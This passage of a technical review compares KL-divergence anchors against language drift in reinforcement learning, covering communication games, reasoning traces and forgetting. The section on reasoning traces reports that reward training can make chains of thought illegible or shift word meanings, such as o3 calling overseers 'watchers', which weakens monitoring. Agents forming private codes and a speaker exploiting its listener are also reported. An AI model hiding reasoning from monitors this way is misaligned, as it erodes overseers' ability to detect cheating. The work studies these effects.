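| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | +13.2 | −1.7 | +3.0 |

Forward KL helped most where reward training had reduced diversity the most. It hurt only in the last row of the table, where the starting model solved few problems and reward training greatly increased the number it could solve. Keeping such a model close to its original answers mainly preserves its failures. Reverse KL shows no comparable trend.

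This pattern is suggestive, but the table exaggerates it. The score without a penalty enters the first two columns with opposite signs, so a score that was low by chance would make both the loss and the benefit of forward KL look larger. Three of the rows come from the same SQL runs, and the last row uses a different kind of forward penalty. A better test would apply the same stored-answer anchor to a weak and a strong starting model, with enough training runs to measure the noise.

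## Change of form and meaning in communication games

A model can keep its variety and still stop using words as people do. Researchers measured this most directly between 2019 and 2021, in games where one model sends a message to another. They used human translations or human listeners to measure how far the messages had moved from ordinary usage. Most of the models were small recurrent networks, an older and much weaker design than today's language models, so the results are weak evidence of how fast a modern model would drift. They are still useful here because some of the experiments apply both kinds of anchor to the same task.

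### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game from two translation models. The first translated French sentences into English, and the second translated that English into German. Each model had one layer of 256 units and had learned its own language pair from TED talks. The two then trained together on picture captions, with a reward that depended only on the German. Training did not use the human English versions of the captions, so they could be used to measure drift.

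The measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With a language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With a language model of captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |

Training on the reward alone improved the German but made the English incoherent. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second model still produced German about an older man in black.

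In the last two rows, the reward also included the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model. This restored the form of the English more than its content. On the TED talks, the model used 72% of the determiners (words such as "the") in the human translation, up from 57%. For nouns the share rose only from 38% to 39%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%.

The anchored model also relied too heavily on common words. It used 2,438 different tokens on a set of captions where people used 3,046, and it was fond of quotation marks, which are frequent in language-modelling corpora but rare in captions. A likelihood reward without an entropy term favours the single most probable text, but Lee and colleagues did include an entropy bonus, with its own weight. If the likelihood has weight β and the entropy has weight η, the optimum is proportional to

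p(y)^(β/η) exp(R(y)/η),

where p is the language model. When β is twice η, a phrase that is twice as common as another under p becomes four times as common in the policy, at equal reward. Only equal weights give a true reverse KL penalty, so a sharper distribution is possible even with the bonus.

Some words changed meaning altogether. One model trained on the reward alone wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", and the second model correctly translated it as "Kind". No training data linked the two words. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps less often with the language-model reward, and not at all once they added a reward for matching the message to its picture.

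### Why text alone does not fix meanings

In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained a sender and a receiver from scratch to identify one picture among 128, and penalised the sender's divergence from a language model of captions. They warned that the penalty would make messages statistically similar to English without preserving the meanings of words, so that "red" might come to stand for blue.

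The reason is visible in an identity. Let x be the picture, y the message, and q a language model that has no access to the picture. Then

average over x of KL(π(· | x) || q) = I(x; y) + KL(π̄ || q),

where π̄ is the sender's overall distribution of messages and I(x; y), the mutual information, measures how much a message reveals about the picture. If the sender exchanges two equally common words everywhere, neither term changes.

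Suppose red and blue balls are equally common, and a sender names the colour correctly 99% of the time. A second sender does the same with the two words swapped. The table compares two anchors, with the divergences computed separately for each picture. The "text alone" anchor gives "red" and "blue" a probability of 50% each, and the "paired" anchor matches the first sender.

| Anchor | Correct sender | Sender with swapped words |
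|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, text alone | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Forward KL, text alone | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Reverse KL, text paired with pictures | 0 | 4.50 |
| Forward KL, text paired with pictures | 0 | 4.50 |

Neither direction of KL divergence penalises a swap of word meanings unless the anchor links words to pictures, in which case both penalise it equally. The usual RLHF penalty has a similar link between input and output, since the reference model receives the same prompt as the policy.

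Because of the first term of the identity, a text-only reverse KL penalty also penalizes the sender for being informative. In the experiment by Havrylov and Titov, the receiver chose correctly 95.7% of the time without the penalty and 52.5% with it. A receiver that read human captions also chose correctly 52.5% of the time.

In the translation game, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried a reverse KL penalty towards a language model of captions and found that both the English and the German came out worse than with no anchor at all. They blame the entropy term, and got better results without it. Another possible explanation is that the language model never saw the French sentence. If a caption has a probability of e⁻³⁰ under that model, a translator that confidently gives the right caption is penalised 30 nats even though its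 English has not drifted. The penalty alone would be lowest for a translator that ignored the French and sampled captions at random from the language model. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against a reverse KL penalty towards the frozen translator.

### The picture game

Lazaridou and colleagues came closest to comparing the anchors directly. They used the game described at the start, where a speaker describes one of two pictures. The pictures were 10,000 cartoon scenes, each with about six human captions. The supervised anchor was an ordinary captioning loss on these pictures and captions, with a weight of 0.1 or 1. The other anchor was a KL term with a weight of 0.1.

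Lazaridou and colleagues give no formula for the KL term. They describe a divergence between the pretrained and fine-tuned models and cite Havrylov and Titov, whose formula is KL(policy || language model), or reverse KL. Havrylov and Titov's wording, "from the natural language to the learned protocol", could suggest forward KL. Reverse KL is the most likely reading, but Lazaridou and colleagues do not state whether they put the estimate in the reward or the loss, so the direction of the updates is less certain.

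The table shows results on pairs of similar pictures. The second column gives the average log-probability of the speaker's messages under a separate language model. The "fixed listener" was trained on human captions and then frozen, and it played no part in training these speakers.

| Speaker | Log-probability | Success with training partner | With fixed listener | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
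| Captioning only | −8.63 | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Reward, no anchor | −442.00 | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Reward and KL term | −11.75 | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Reward and supervised loss, weight 0.1 | −18.08 | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Reward and supervised loss, weight 1 | −10.68 | 90% | 69% | 69% |

Both anchors prevented the collapse of grammar. The supervised loss did slightly better at full weight, although the measure is the likelihood half of reverse KL and should favour the KL term if anything. This is compatible with the earlier result that forward KL hardly penalises nonsense, because that result concerns a policy that writes nonsense only some of the time. The penalty rises to 6.9 nats for a policy that writes nonsense 99.9% of the time. The captions also covered the same kind of picture as the game, so the speaker could not easily keep one style for captions and another for messages.

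The two anchors performed about equally well with human listeners, at 69% and 71%. Each figure rests on 400 judgements and has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the difference is too small to separate them. Both anchored speakers did worse with people than the captioning model that had never played the game. The anchors limited the damage from reward training, but the training still did not improve communication with people. Another method in the same paper, which left the captioning model unchanged and only learned to choose among its samples, reached 86%.

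The anchors differed in how far the models adapted to each other. The speaker with the supervised loss at full weight succeeded 21 percentage points more often with its partner than with people, compared with 10 points for the speaker with the KL term. But the KL speaker gained much less from training with its partner, so the tightness of the anchor could explain the smaller gap as well as whether it is forward or reverse. The training schedules also differed, since the KL speaker began as a finished captioning model, while the other speaker learned captioning and the game together.

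When Lazaridou and colleagues used the fixed listener to provide the reward, the KL speaker's success with people rose to 75%, compared with 68% for the speaker with the supervised loss at weight 0.1. This is the only sizeable advantage for either anchor with human listeners, and it comes from a single comparison that used the lower weight for the supervised loss.

### Private meanings in ordinary sentences

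The message "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, came from a further experiment designed to rule out the first two kinds of drift. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only the speaker's selection rule and the listener's language component, the listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also changed the networks that process the pictures, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The speaker and listener were using the message to signal something that its words did not express, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target picture was darker.

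Neither anchor is well suited to preventing this, because each measures how far the speaker's choice of caption departs from the reference, but not whether a person could understand it. Suppose a picture has five equally likely captions, and the speaker always selects the same one when the picture appears beside a certain other picture. The reverse KL is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.16 at a weight of 0.1. A helpful speaker that selects the only caption that distinguishes the two pictures receives the same penalty. Forward KL also treats the two speakers alike.

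*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses how such conventions form. In its simplest game, an instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue", and an executor presses a button. Let a be the probability that the instructor sends the message that literally names the correct button, and b the probability that the executor presses the button named. Under gradient ascent on the reward, a changes in proportion to b − ½ and b in proportion to a − ½. The sum a + b − 1 therefore changes at a rate proportional to its own value, so a + b − 1 never changes sign.

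If the instructor starts at a = 0.3 and the executor at b = 0.6, a + b is below 1, and training ends with an executor that presses blue whenever it reads "push red". The pair then earns the full reward. Each message still appears half the time, so a text-only anchor would not register any change.

Jacob and colleagues found a similar effect in a strategy game where the instructor could only choose among 500 common instructions written by people. After joint training, the executor sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen, probably because spearmen are slightly stronger in that game. The executor won 65.7% of games with its own instructor but 48.4% with one that had only imitated people, although that instructor may also have been a weaker strategist. A private code is harder to sustain when several partners with different needs share it, and training one executor with separate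 instructors for three versions of the rules raised these win rates to 76.5% and 60.7%.

### When the supervised anchor fails late in training

In the translation game, Lu and colleagues compared the supervised anchor with a method they call seeded iterated learning. It starts by making a copy of the current model. The copy is called the teacher, and the original is the student. The teacher trains on the task for a few thousand steps and then translates a set of French sentences, always choosing its most probable next word. The student trains to imitate these translations for a few hundred steps, and the cycle repeats with a new teacher. Unlike the supervised anchor, this method uses no human English after pretraining.

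The idea comes from theories of how languages stay regular as each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous one's speech. A student that imitates its teacher briefly picks up the teacher's regular habits more readily than its irregular ones. In a simpler game, the benefit shrank when the student imitated the teacher's full probabilities for too long, which suggests that it then learned the irregularities too.

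These experiments replaced policy gradients with an approximation that passes the German loss back through the English words. The table shows each model at its best German score. "Picture retrieval" is how often a separate program, given the English, found the right picture among twenty.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Picture retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
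| Task only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Supervised loss, α = 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Supervised loss, α = 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Supervised loss, α = 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

At α = 1, the supervised anchor kept both the form and the meaning of the English, with little harm to the German. Its data were French sentences with human English translations, so it was a paired anchor.

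When people saw only the English, and so could judge only its form, they preferred the starting model's sentences to the supervised model's in 69% of comparisons. When they also saw the French and could judge meaning, they preferred the supervised model's in 60%, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Selecting each model at its best German score can hide what happens later. In a follow-up with longer runs, Lu and colleagues found that the supervised model's English suddenly and reproducibly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Until then, the model had given human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did. Lu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two losses, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine stayed near zero early in training and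 turned negative when the English collapsed.

A short calculation shows why this could matter. Let g_t be the gradient of the task loss and g_s the gradient of the supervised loss. A small training step of size δ changes the supervised loss by about

−δ (g_s · g_t + α |g_s|²),

so the loss rises whenever the cosine is below −α |g_s| / |g_t|. If the task gradient is ten times as long as the supervised one and α is 1, a cosine of −0.1 is enough to cancel the anchor. Doubling α moves the limit to −0.2. This fits the finding that a larger α mostly delayed the collapse and also lowered the German score. The evidence is still a correlation, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear. Their leading explanation is the mismatch between the TED talks in the anchor and the captions in the game.

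Their remedy combines the methods by training the teacher on the task and the human text together. The student only imitates the teacher, so it never receives the two conflicting gradients. This avoided the collapse and had the highest final English BLEU of the methods tested, with a similar German score. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, but not as well as the supervised anchor. Adding human text directly to the student's imitation data worked less well and was very sensitive to the proportion of human text.

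### Fixed listeners and a transformer speaker

A speaker cannot develop a private code with a fixed listener, but it can still exploit the listener's mistakes. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) trained a speaker with a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens to indicate one of three coloured shapes to a listener. The speaker succeeded 98% of the time with the listener that provided its reward, but only about 36% of the time with new listeners, compared with 33% for guessing. Only 1% of its tokens were ones found in ordinary descriptions of shapes. The training listener made confident predictions about strings it had never seen, much like a reward model that overrates strange text. Averaging 30 listeners during training raised the share of ordinary tokens to 48% and closed most of the gap with new listeners.

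Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022), in *Know your audience*, moved this kind of game to a pretrained transformer. They froze the language model, the image encoder and the listeners, and trained only a small component connecting images to the language model. The speaker earned a reward when one listener identified the picture and another did not. When the second listener saw only shades of grey, the speaker learned to name colours and little else, so a caption about a cyclist became "a red and white". Likelihoods from a separate language model indicated little structural drift, but on real photographs both listeners did far worse than before training. Freezing most of the weights served as the anchor. The experiment did not compare KL directions, so it leaves open whether the results from recurrent networks hold for transformers.

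### Which changes each anchor penalises

The table combines the calculations above with the experiments.

| Anchor | Broken grammar | Changed word meanings | Private conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL from a language model of text alone | strongly | no | no |
| Reverse KL from the starting model, given the same input | strongly | yes | only as a change in frequency |
| Supervised loss on text alone | weakly until it is common | no | no |
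| Supervised loss on text paired with its subject | weakly until it is common | yes | only as a change in frequency |

For preserving word meanings, using human text paired with what it describes matters more than the direction of the KL divergence. Anchoring to the starting model can only preserve the meanings it had already learned, whereas paired human data can also correct its mistakes. Preventing private conventions requires information about what the listener has to distinguish, which neither anchor normally contains. Human captions written to tell two pictures apart would supply it, because people would seldom write "Mike has a hat" when Mike wears one in both.

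## Change of form and meaning in reasoning traces

In the communication games, a message had to be useful to a second model. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought for its own later use, and a reward on the final answer does not require that text to be readable. People who oversee AI systems search the traces for signs of cheating or deception, and they can be misled if the words no longer mean what they appear to mean. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls preserving such monitoring a core goal, but the model's card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. That decrease may not come from a change in language, since a model can also mislead a monitor in plain English.

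### Mixed languages

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known early case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The model's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

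The developers first trained the next model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) examines why smaller models change the language they reason in. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics in Ukrainian, the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. The model occasionally reasoned in English and succeeded more often when it did, so English earned more reward. Harder problems strengthened the effect. A small Qwen model kept 94% of its words in Korean after training on school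 mathematics, but only 14.5% after harder problems were added. In the Ukrainian run, a language-consistency reward almost completely prevented the switch to English but modestly reduced accuracy.

A simplified version of the Ukrainian case shows how much an anchor could limit the switch to English. In this version, training can change only how often the policy reasons in English. The policy succeeds 54% of the time when it reasons in Ukrainian and 71% when it reasons in English, and the reference model uses English for 1% of these prompts. A reverse KL penalty with β = 0.05 would hold English to about 23% of traces. With β = 0.001, the weight DeepSeek used, switching entirely to English would raise the reward by 0.17 and incur a penalty of only 0.0046. A supervised loss on Ukrainian solutions would do little better at that weight, keeping 0.6% of traces in Ukrainian.

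Rewarding the language directly is more effective, but it shares a limitation with the reverse KL penalty. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that rewarding reasoning in the prompt's language works only if the initial model sometimes reasons in that language already, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Models trained with this reward on several languages also reasoned in the prompt's language when it was one they had not trained on. But for some combinations of model and language, rewarding English reasoning instead gave much higher accuracy.

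Mixing languages does not seem to be useful in itself. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), denser mixing had no significant effect on accuracy. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also mix languages, so it is debatable whether mixing counts as language drift. Later models still do it. According to a system card quoted in the comments on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context.

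### Unreadable passages

Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found nonsensical passages in otherwise valid reasoning by leading models. Removing these passages considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models were using them.

Part of this evidence has since weakened. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test on a copy of DeepSeek-R1 run by a different company. According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, GPT-4o gave the new traces an average illegibility score of 2.28, compared with 4.3 for the originals. No new trace scored above 5, whereas a fifth of the originals had scored at least 7. On the questions with the least legible original traces, the new copy was wrong 48% of the time and the old one 78%. A badly configured copy probably produced much of the gibberish. Jose agreed that the original paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still thought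 its results suggested that models get some use from illegible text.

The evidence from OpenAI's models is stronger. The technology news site The Decoder describes a study that found words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "illusions" far more often in reasoning traces than in ordinary web text. Some odd terms, such as "watchers" for human overseers, had fairly stable meanings, but the meanings of others shifted. OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that during o3's reinforcement learning, terms such as "scoreboard" increasingly referred to whatever was grading or overseeing the model.

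Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about whether reward training usually has such effects. One argues that o3 is an exception, because the traces of most other developers' models, including some more capable ones, are close to ordinary English. A researcher who studied o3 replies that those developers may have trained the traces to be readable. The researcher also says that the changes of meaning in o3's traces came from reward training, but that its repetitive loops, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", came almost entirely from later safety training, which included supervised training on the traces. If so, supervised training does not automatically make reasoning more readable.

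### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller ask what each kind of training permits in principle. They measure drift as forward KL from human language, applied here to texts made up of a chain of thought and an answer. They assume that texts have a maximum length and that human language, the supervised training distribution and every trained model assign nonzero probability to each possible text.

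Their first theorem is that training on answers alone permits unlimited drift. A policy could, for each problem, always write the chain of thought that people are least likely to write and then give the right answer. Mixing this policy with the starting model in growing proportions never lowers the reward, but the probability of every other chain of thought approaches zero, so forward KL grows without limit. The theorem does not show that training is likely to follow this path.

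The second theorem states that supervised training keeps drift below a finite limit. If D is the distribution of the training text, drift from human language p splits into two parts:

KL(p || π) = KL(p || D) + E_p[log(D/π)].

The first part does not change during training. The second part is an average over human texts, whereas training controls the average of the same quantity over D. The proof relates the two averages using the largest ratio of a text's probability under p to its probability under D. This ratio is finite and the supervised loss never rises above its starting value, so the second part stays finite too.

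The limit can be too large to be useful. If D is human language itself, the limit equals the starting model's drift. But if one text is a million times more likely in human language than in D, the limit in the proof is about a million nats or more. For comparison, a model that picks 256 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 has a drift of at most about 3,000 nats. The theorem also applies to the distribution the training data was drawn from rather than to the dataset itself, because a finite dataset gives most texts zero probability.

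The third theorem states that any limit on drift lowers the best attainable reward. A policy with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so this policy's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of it into the best policy within some limit raises the reward. The mixture must therefore lie outside the limit, since otherwise the policy without the mixture would not have been the best within it.

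Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning as models improve. The proof does not establish this, because the drift it requires can come entirely from making fewer mistakes. A policy could move probability from wrong human solutions to right ones, keeping the right ones in their usual proportions, and still write only what a person might write. If people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, reaching 99.9% accuracy this way requires a drift of 0.37 nats. If they solve it once in a million attempts, reaching 99% accuracy requires 4.6 nats.

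Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and argue that on such hard problems, a policy with ordinary human reasoning would have to give right answers after wrong reasoning, so the reasoning would have changed its meaning. But a policy can also favour the rare human solutions that work. The theorem does not address whether training would, in practice, find those solutions before it finds something less readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem also leaves open how quickly drift must rise with reward, and they did not test it experimentally.

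### Drift and legibility

A model can have low drift and still write unreadable text. If it writes gibberish in half its answers and otherwise writes exactly as people do, the earlier formula, −ln(1 − ε), limits its drift to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long or strange the gibberish is. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) made the same point about images in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. Mixing 1% of a good model with 99% noise lowers the log-likelihood of real images by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The half-gibberish model's reverse KL would be much higher than its drift, at 13.1 nats if human language gave the gibberish a total probability of 10⁻¹².

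Drift, as defined here, is more sensitive to odd words that appear in nearly every trace than to gibberish confined to some traces. If each token has a 1% chance of being a nonsense word, a clean answer of 500 tokens keeps only 0.7% of its usual probability, and drift is about 5.0 nats.

Conversely, a policy can write readable text and still have high drift. A policy that always gives the same flawless human solution to each problem has infinite drift because it never writes the other solutions. Forward KL measures loss of diversity and loss of legibility together, so the first theorem would hold even for policies that write only good English.

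### A legibility test on small models

Since nobody can compute this kind of drift, Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They trained three base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, either on human solutions or with a reward for correct answers. They ran each combination of model and training method five times.

The test partly follows *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). Sullivan and Koller cut each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 90%. They then gave each fragment, without the question, to three small chat models, which predicted the original model's answer. A prediction counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. The legibility figures below are areas under the curve of the difference between the two kinds of training, so negative values mean that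 reward-trained models were harder to follow.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
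| Legibility to sister models, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Reward training made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow but hardly affected Qwen's. Sullivan and Koller attribute this difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, the models went on to generate more questions after answering, and the grader counted only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was already right on 41% of problems, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop there. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. If reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, only these two would be expected to develop new ways of writing.

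The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. Qwen also differed from the others in size, training data and ability to learn from rewards. The task was harder for Gemma than for Llama, but Gemma's reasoning traces became less difficult to read. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to the scarcity of rewards when a model seldom succeeds.

The comparison may also favour supervised training. GSM8K is widely used, so the readers may have learned from solutions like those the supervised models imitated. The test also depends on when the deciding calculation appears, since a clear trace that leaves it to the end gives readers less to work with. The readers were also models, and people may struggle with different things. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) describes work by Clark, Martin and Mahowald, who found that AI-generated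 text relies more than human writing on constructions known to slow readers down.

The traces show some real changes. A reward-trained Llama wrote that Siobhan has "2 fewer jewels than Aaron, which is 2 - 25 = 23", following the order of the words instead of the arithmetic. In another problem, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. A reward-trained Gemma reached the correct total of 120 by adding 20 to 50 + 50 = 100, but it falsely described the 100 as the number of friends Lily has. Supervised training did not eliminate such faults, and one supervised Gemma trace contains "15 - 15 = 5".

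In the last row of the table, the readers were the other runs of the same model with the same type of training. For both Llama and Gemma, reward-trained runs interpreted one another's traces less well than supervised runs did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifts in its own direction, so a model with the same training may not be a reliable monitor. But the supervised runs had all imitated the same solutions, so they would naturally be more similar.

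### How far anchored training can drift

These theorems and experiments compare supervised training with reward training, but many developers combine a reward with an anchor. The reward-trained models in the experiments were trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. A short calculation shows how far an anchored policy can drift.

Let R(π) be the policy's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a supervised anchor of weight β, training maximises R(π) − β CE(p, π). If the trained policy scores at least as well on this whole objective as the starting policy π₀, then

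CE(p, π) − CE(p, π₀) ≤ [R(π) − R(π₀)]/β ≤ 1/β.

Cross-entropy and forward KL differ by a constant, so forward KL can also rise by at most 1/β. With a reverse KL penalty, the policy starts at zero divergence from the reference model, and the same argument gives

KL(π || π_ref) ≤ [R(π) − R(π_ref)]/β ≤ 1/β.

The second bound doesn't limit forward KL, which is infinite for any policy that completely drops a form, even when reverse KL is tiny.

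At the exact optimum under the reverse KL penalty, however, forward KL is limited too. The optimal policy is π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z. The exponential is at least 1 and Z is at most exp(1/β), so every text keeps at least a fraction exp(−1/β) of its reference probability. Forward KL from the reference model is therefore at most 1/β, and drift from human language, as Sullivan and Koller define it, can exceed the reference model's drift by at most 1/β. The unlimited drift in their first theorem cannot occur at the optimum under either anchor, provided that the corpus used for the supervised anchor represents human language on the same prompts.

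An anchor need not reduce accuracy much, either. The formula derived earlier implies that the optimal policy under a supervised anchor of weight β is wrong at most a fraction β of the time. If people are right half the time and β is 0.05, the optimal policy is right 97.6% of the time, with a drift of 1.18 nats.

How useful the bounds are depends on β.

| β | Bound, 1/β | Average per token in a 500-token answer |
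|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 0.05 | 20 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 0.001 | 1,000 nats | 2 nats |

At β = 0.001, the KL penalties rule out almost nothing. A drop of 1,000 nats in log-probability makes a text about 10⁴³⁴ times less probable. Under the reverse penalty, a policy that starts with no reward would gain by always writing a single string that earned the full reward of 1, if the reference model gave that string a probability above 10⁻⁴³⁴.

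DeepSeek-R1-Zero's anchor was weaker still. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so training used 26 reference models over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty could slow the policy's change within each 400-step stretch, but it did not hold the policy near the original model. The penalty also used the k3 estimator in the loss, so its gradient was closer to that of forward KL than to that of reverse KL.

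A supervised anchor avoids the moving reference, but its bound covers only the prompts and texts in its corpus.

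## Whether direction or the source of the samples matters

Findings about forward KL and forgetting seem to conflict. Two studies from 2025 found that supervised training, a forward KL method, damages a model's other abilities far more than reinforcement learning does. But one of them also found that a model forgets little if its forward KL from the model before training stays small, and Li and colleagues used forward KL on stored answers to protect abilities outside the training task.

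### New data and old behaviour

These findings concern different fixed distributions. Supervised training on a new task lowers KL(p_new || π), where p_new is the distribution of the new solutions. Forgetting is predicted by KL(π₀ || π), where π₀ is the model before training, and this often rises as KL(p_new || π) falls.

Suppose a model π₀ solves a type of problem by method A 90% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and we train it on new data, p_new, in which every solution uses B. At the start, KL(p_new || π) is 2.30 nats and KL(π₀ || π) is zero. Once the trained model π uses B 99% of the time, KL(p_new || π) has fallen to 0.01 and KL(π₀ || π) has risen to 3.82. Both are forward KL, but only KL(π₀ || π) penalises the model for moving away from its old behaviour, so a loss must include that behaviour to anchor the model to it.

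### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised training with reinforcement learning that used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The solutions for supervised training came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and from GPT-4o in chemistry. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

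With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised training improved the new skill but lowered scores on the old tasks, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in those scores. In chemistry, supervised models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off.

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of complete runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a much smaller task. A three-layer network first learned to label pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. It then trained on the digits alone, with any even label accepted for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change explained when fitted with a quadratic curve.

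| Change measured on the new task | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the original network | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL from the original network | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Changes in weights or internal activations | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Shenfeld and colleagues single out forward KL as the best predictor of damage to other tasks, but reverse KL was nearly as good. For the language models, forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. The result supports measuring changes in a model's outputs instead of its weights more strongly than it supports either direction of KL. Shenfeld and colleagues also have no full explanation of why a change measured on the new task should predict this damage.

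If distance from the old model determines forgetting, supervised training on well-chosen labels should cause little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with labels that were always right and otherwise as close as possible to the original network's own choices. They define closeness by forward KL, which is strictly infinite here because the original network gives wrong labels some probability. If the wrong labels are set aside, the closest distribution is the original one restricted to right labels, and minimising reverse KL gives the same result. A network trained on these labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so the supervised loss does not cause forgetting by itself.

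### The same loss on different texts

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own answers, and it usually lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising the probability of right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Who wrote the answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
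|---|---|---|
| The policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | supervised training | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like supervised training, so the difference came from the source of the answers rather than the use of wrong answers.

The comparison between 1–0 Reinforce and supervised training is especially informative about direction. The gradient of 1–0 Reinforce is

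E_{y∼π}[R(y) ∇log π(y)] = a × E_{y∼π_right}[∇log π(y)],

where a is the policy's share of right answers and π_right is the policy restricted to them. This is ordinary supervised training on the policy's own right answers, so each update lowers KL(π_right || π), a forward KL. People usually classify reward training as reverse KL, because that describes the objective as a whole. But the two methods apply the same loss to each text, and only the author of the texts differs. Direction cannot explain why one forgets and the other doesn't.

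Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradients lead to the always-right policy with the lowest KL(π || π₀). The proof requires conditions that neural networks generally do not meet, and it assumes that each step fits π_right almost completely. Real gradient steps fit it only partly, and the equation by Sinha and colleagues shows that such steps favour whichever right answer is already more common.

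In the earlier example with three answers, the starting model gave the right answers A and B probabilities of 45% and 5%. The closest policy that is always right keeps their 9 to 1 ratio and has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats from the starting model. A policy that ends at 80 to 1 has a reverse KL of 0.76, while one that has learned from outside solutions to write only B has 3.00. Reinforcement learning can therefore stay near the original model and still lose most of the probability of a rarer answer. Both studies of forgetting rely on tests of accuracy, which would not show that loss.

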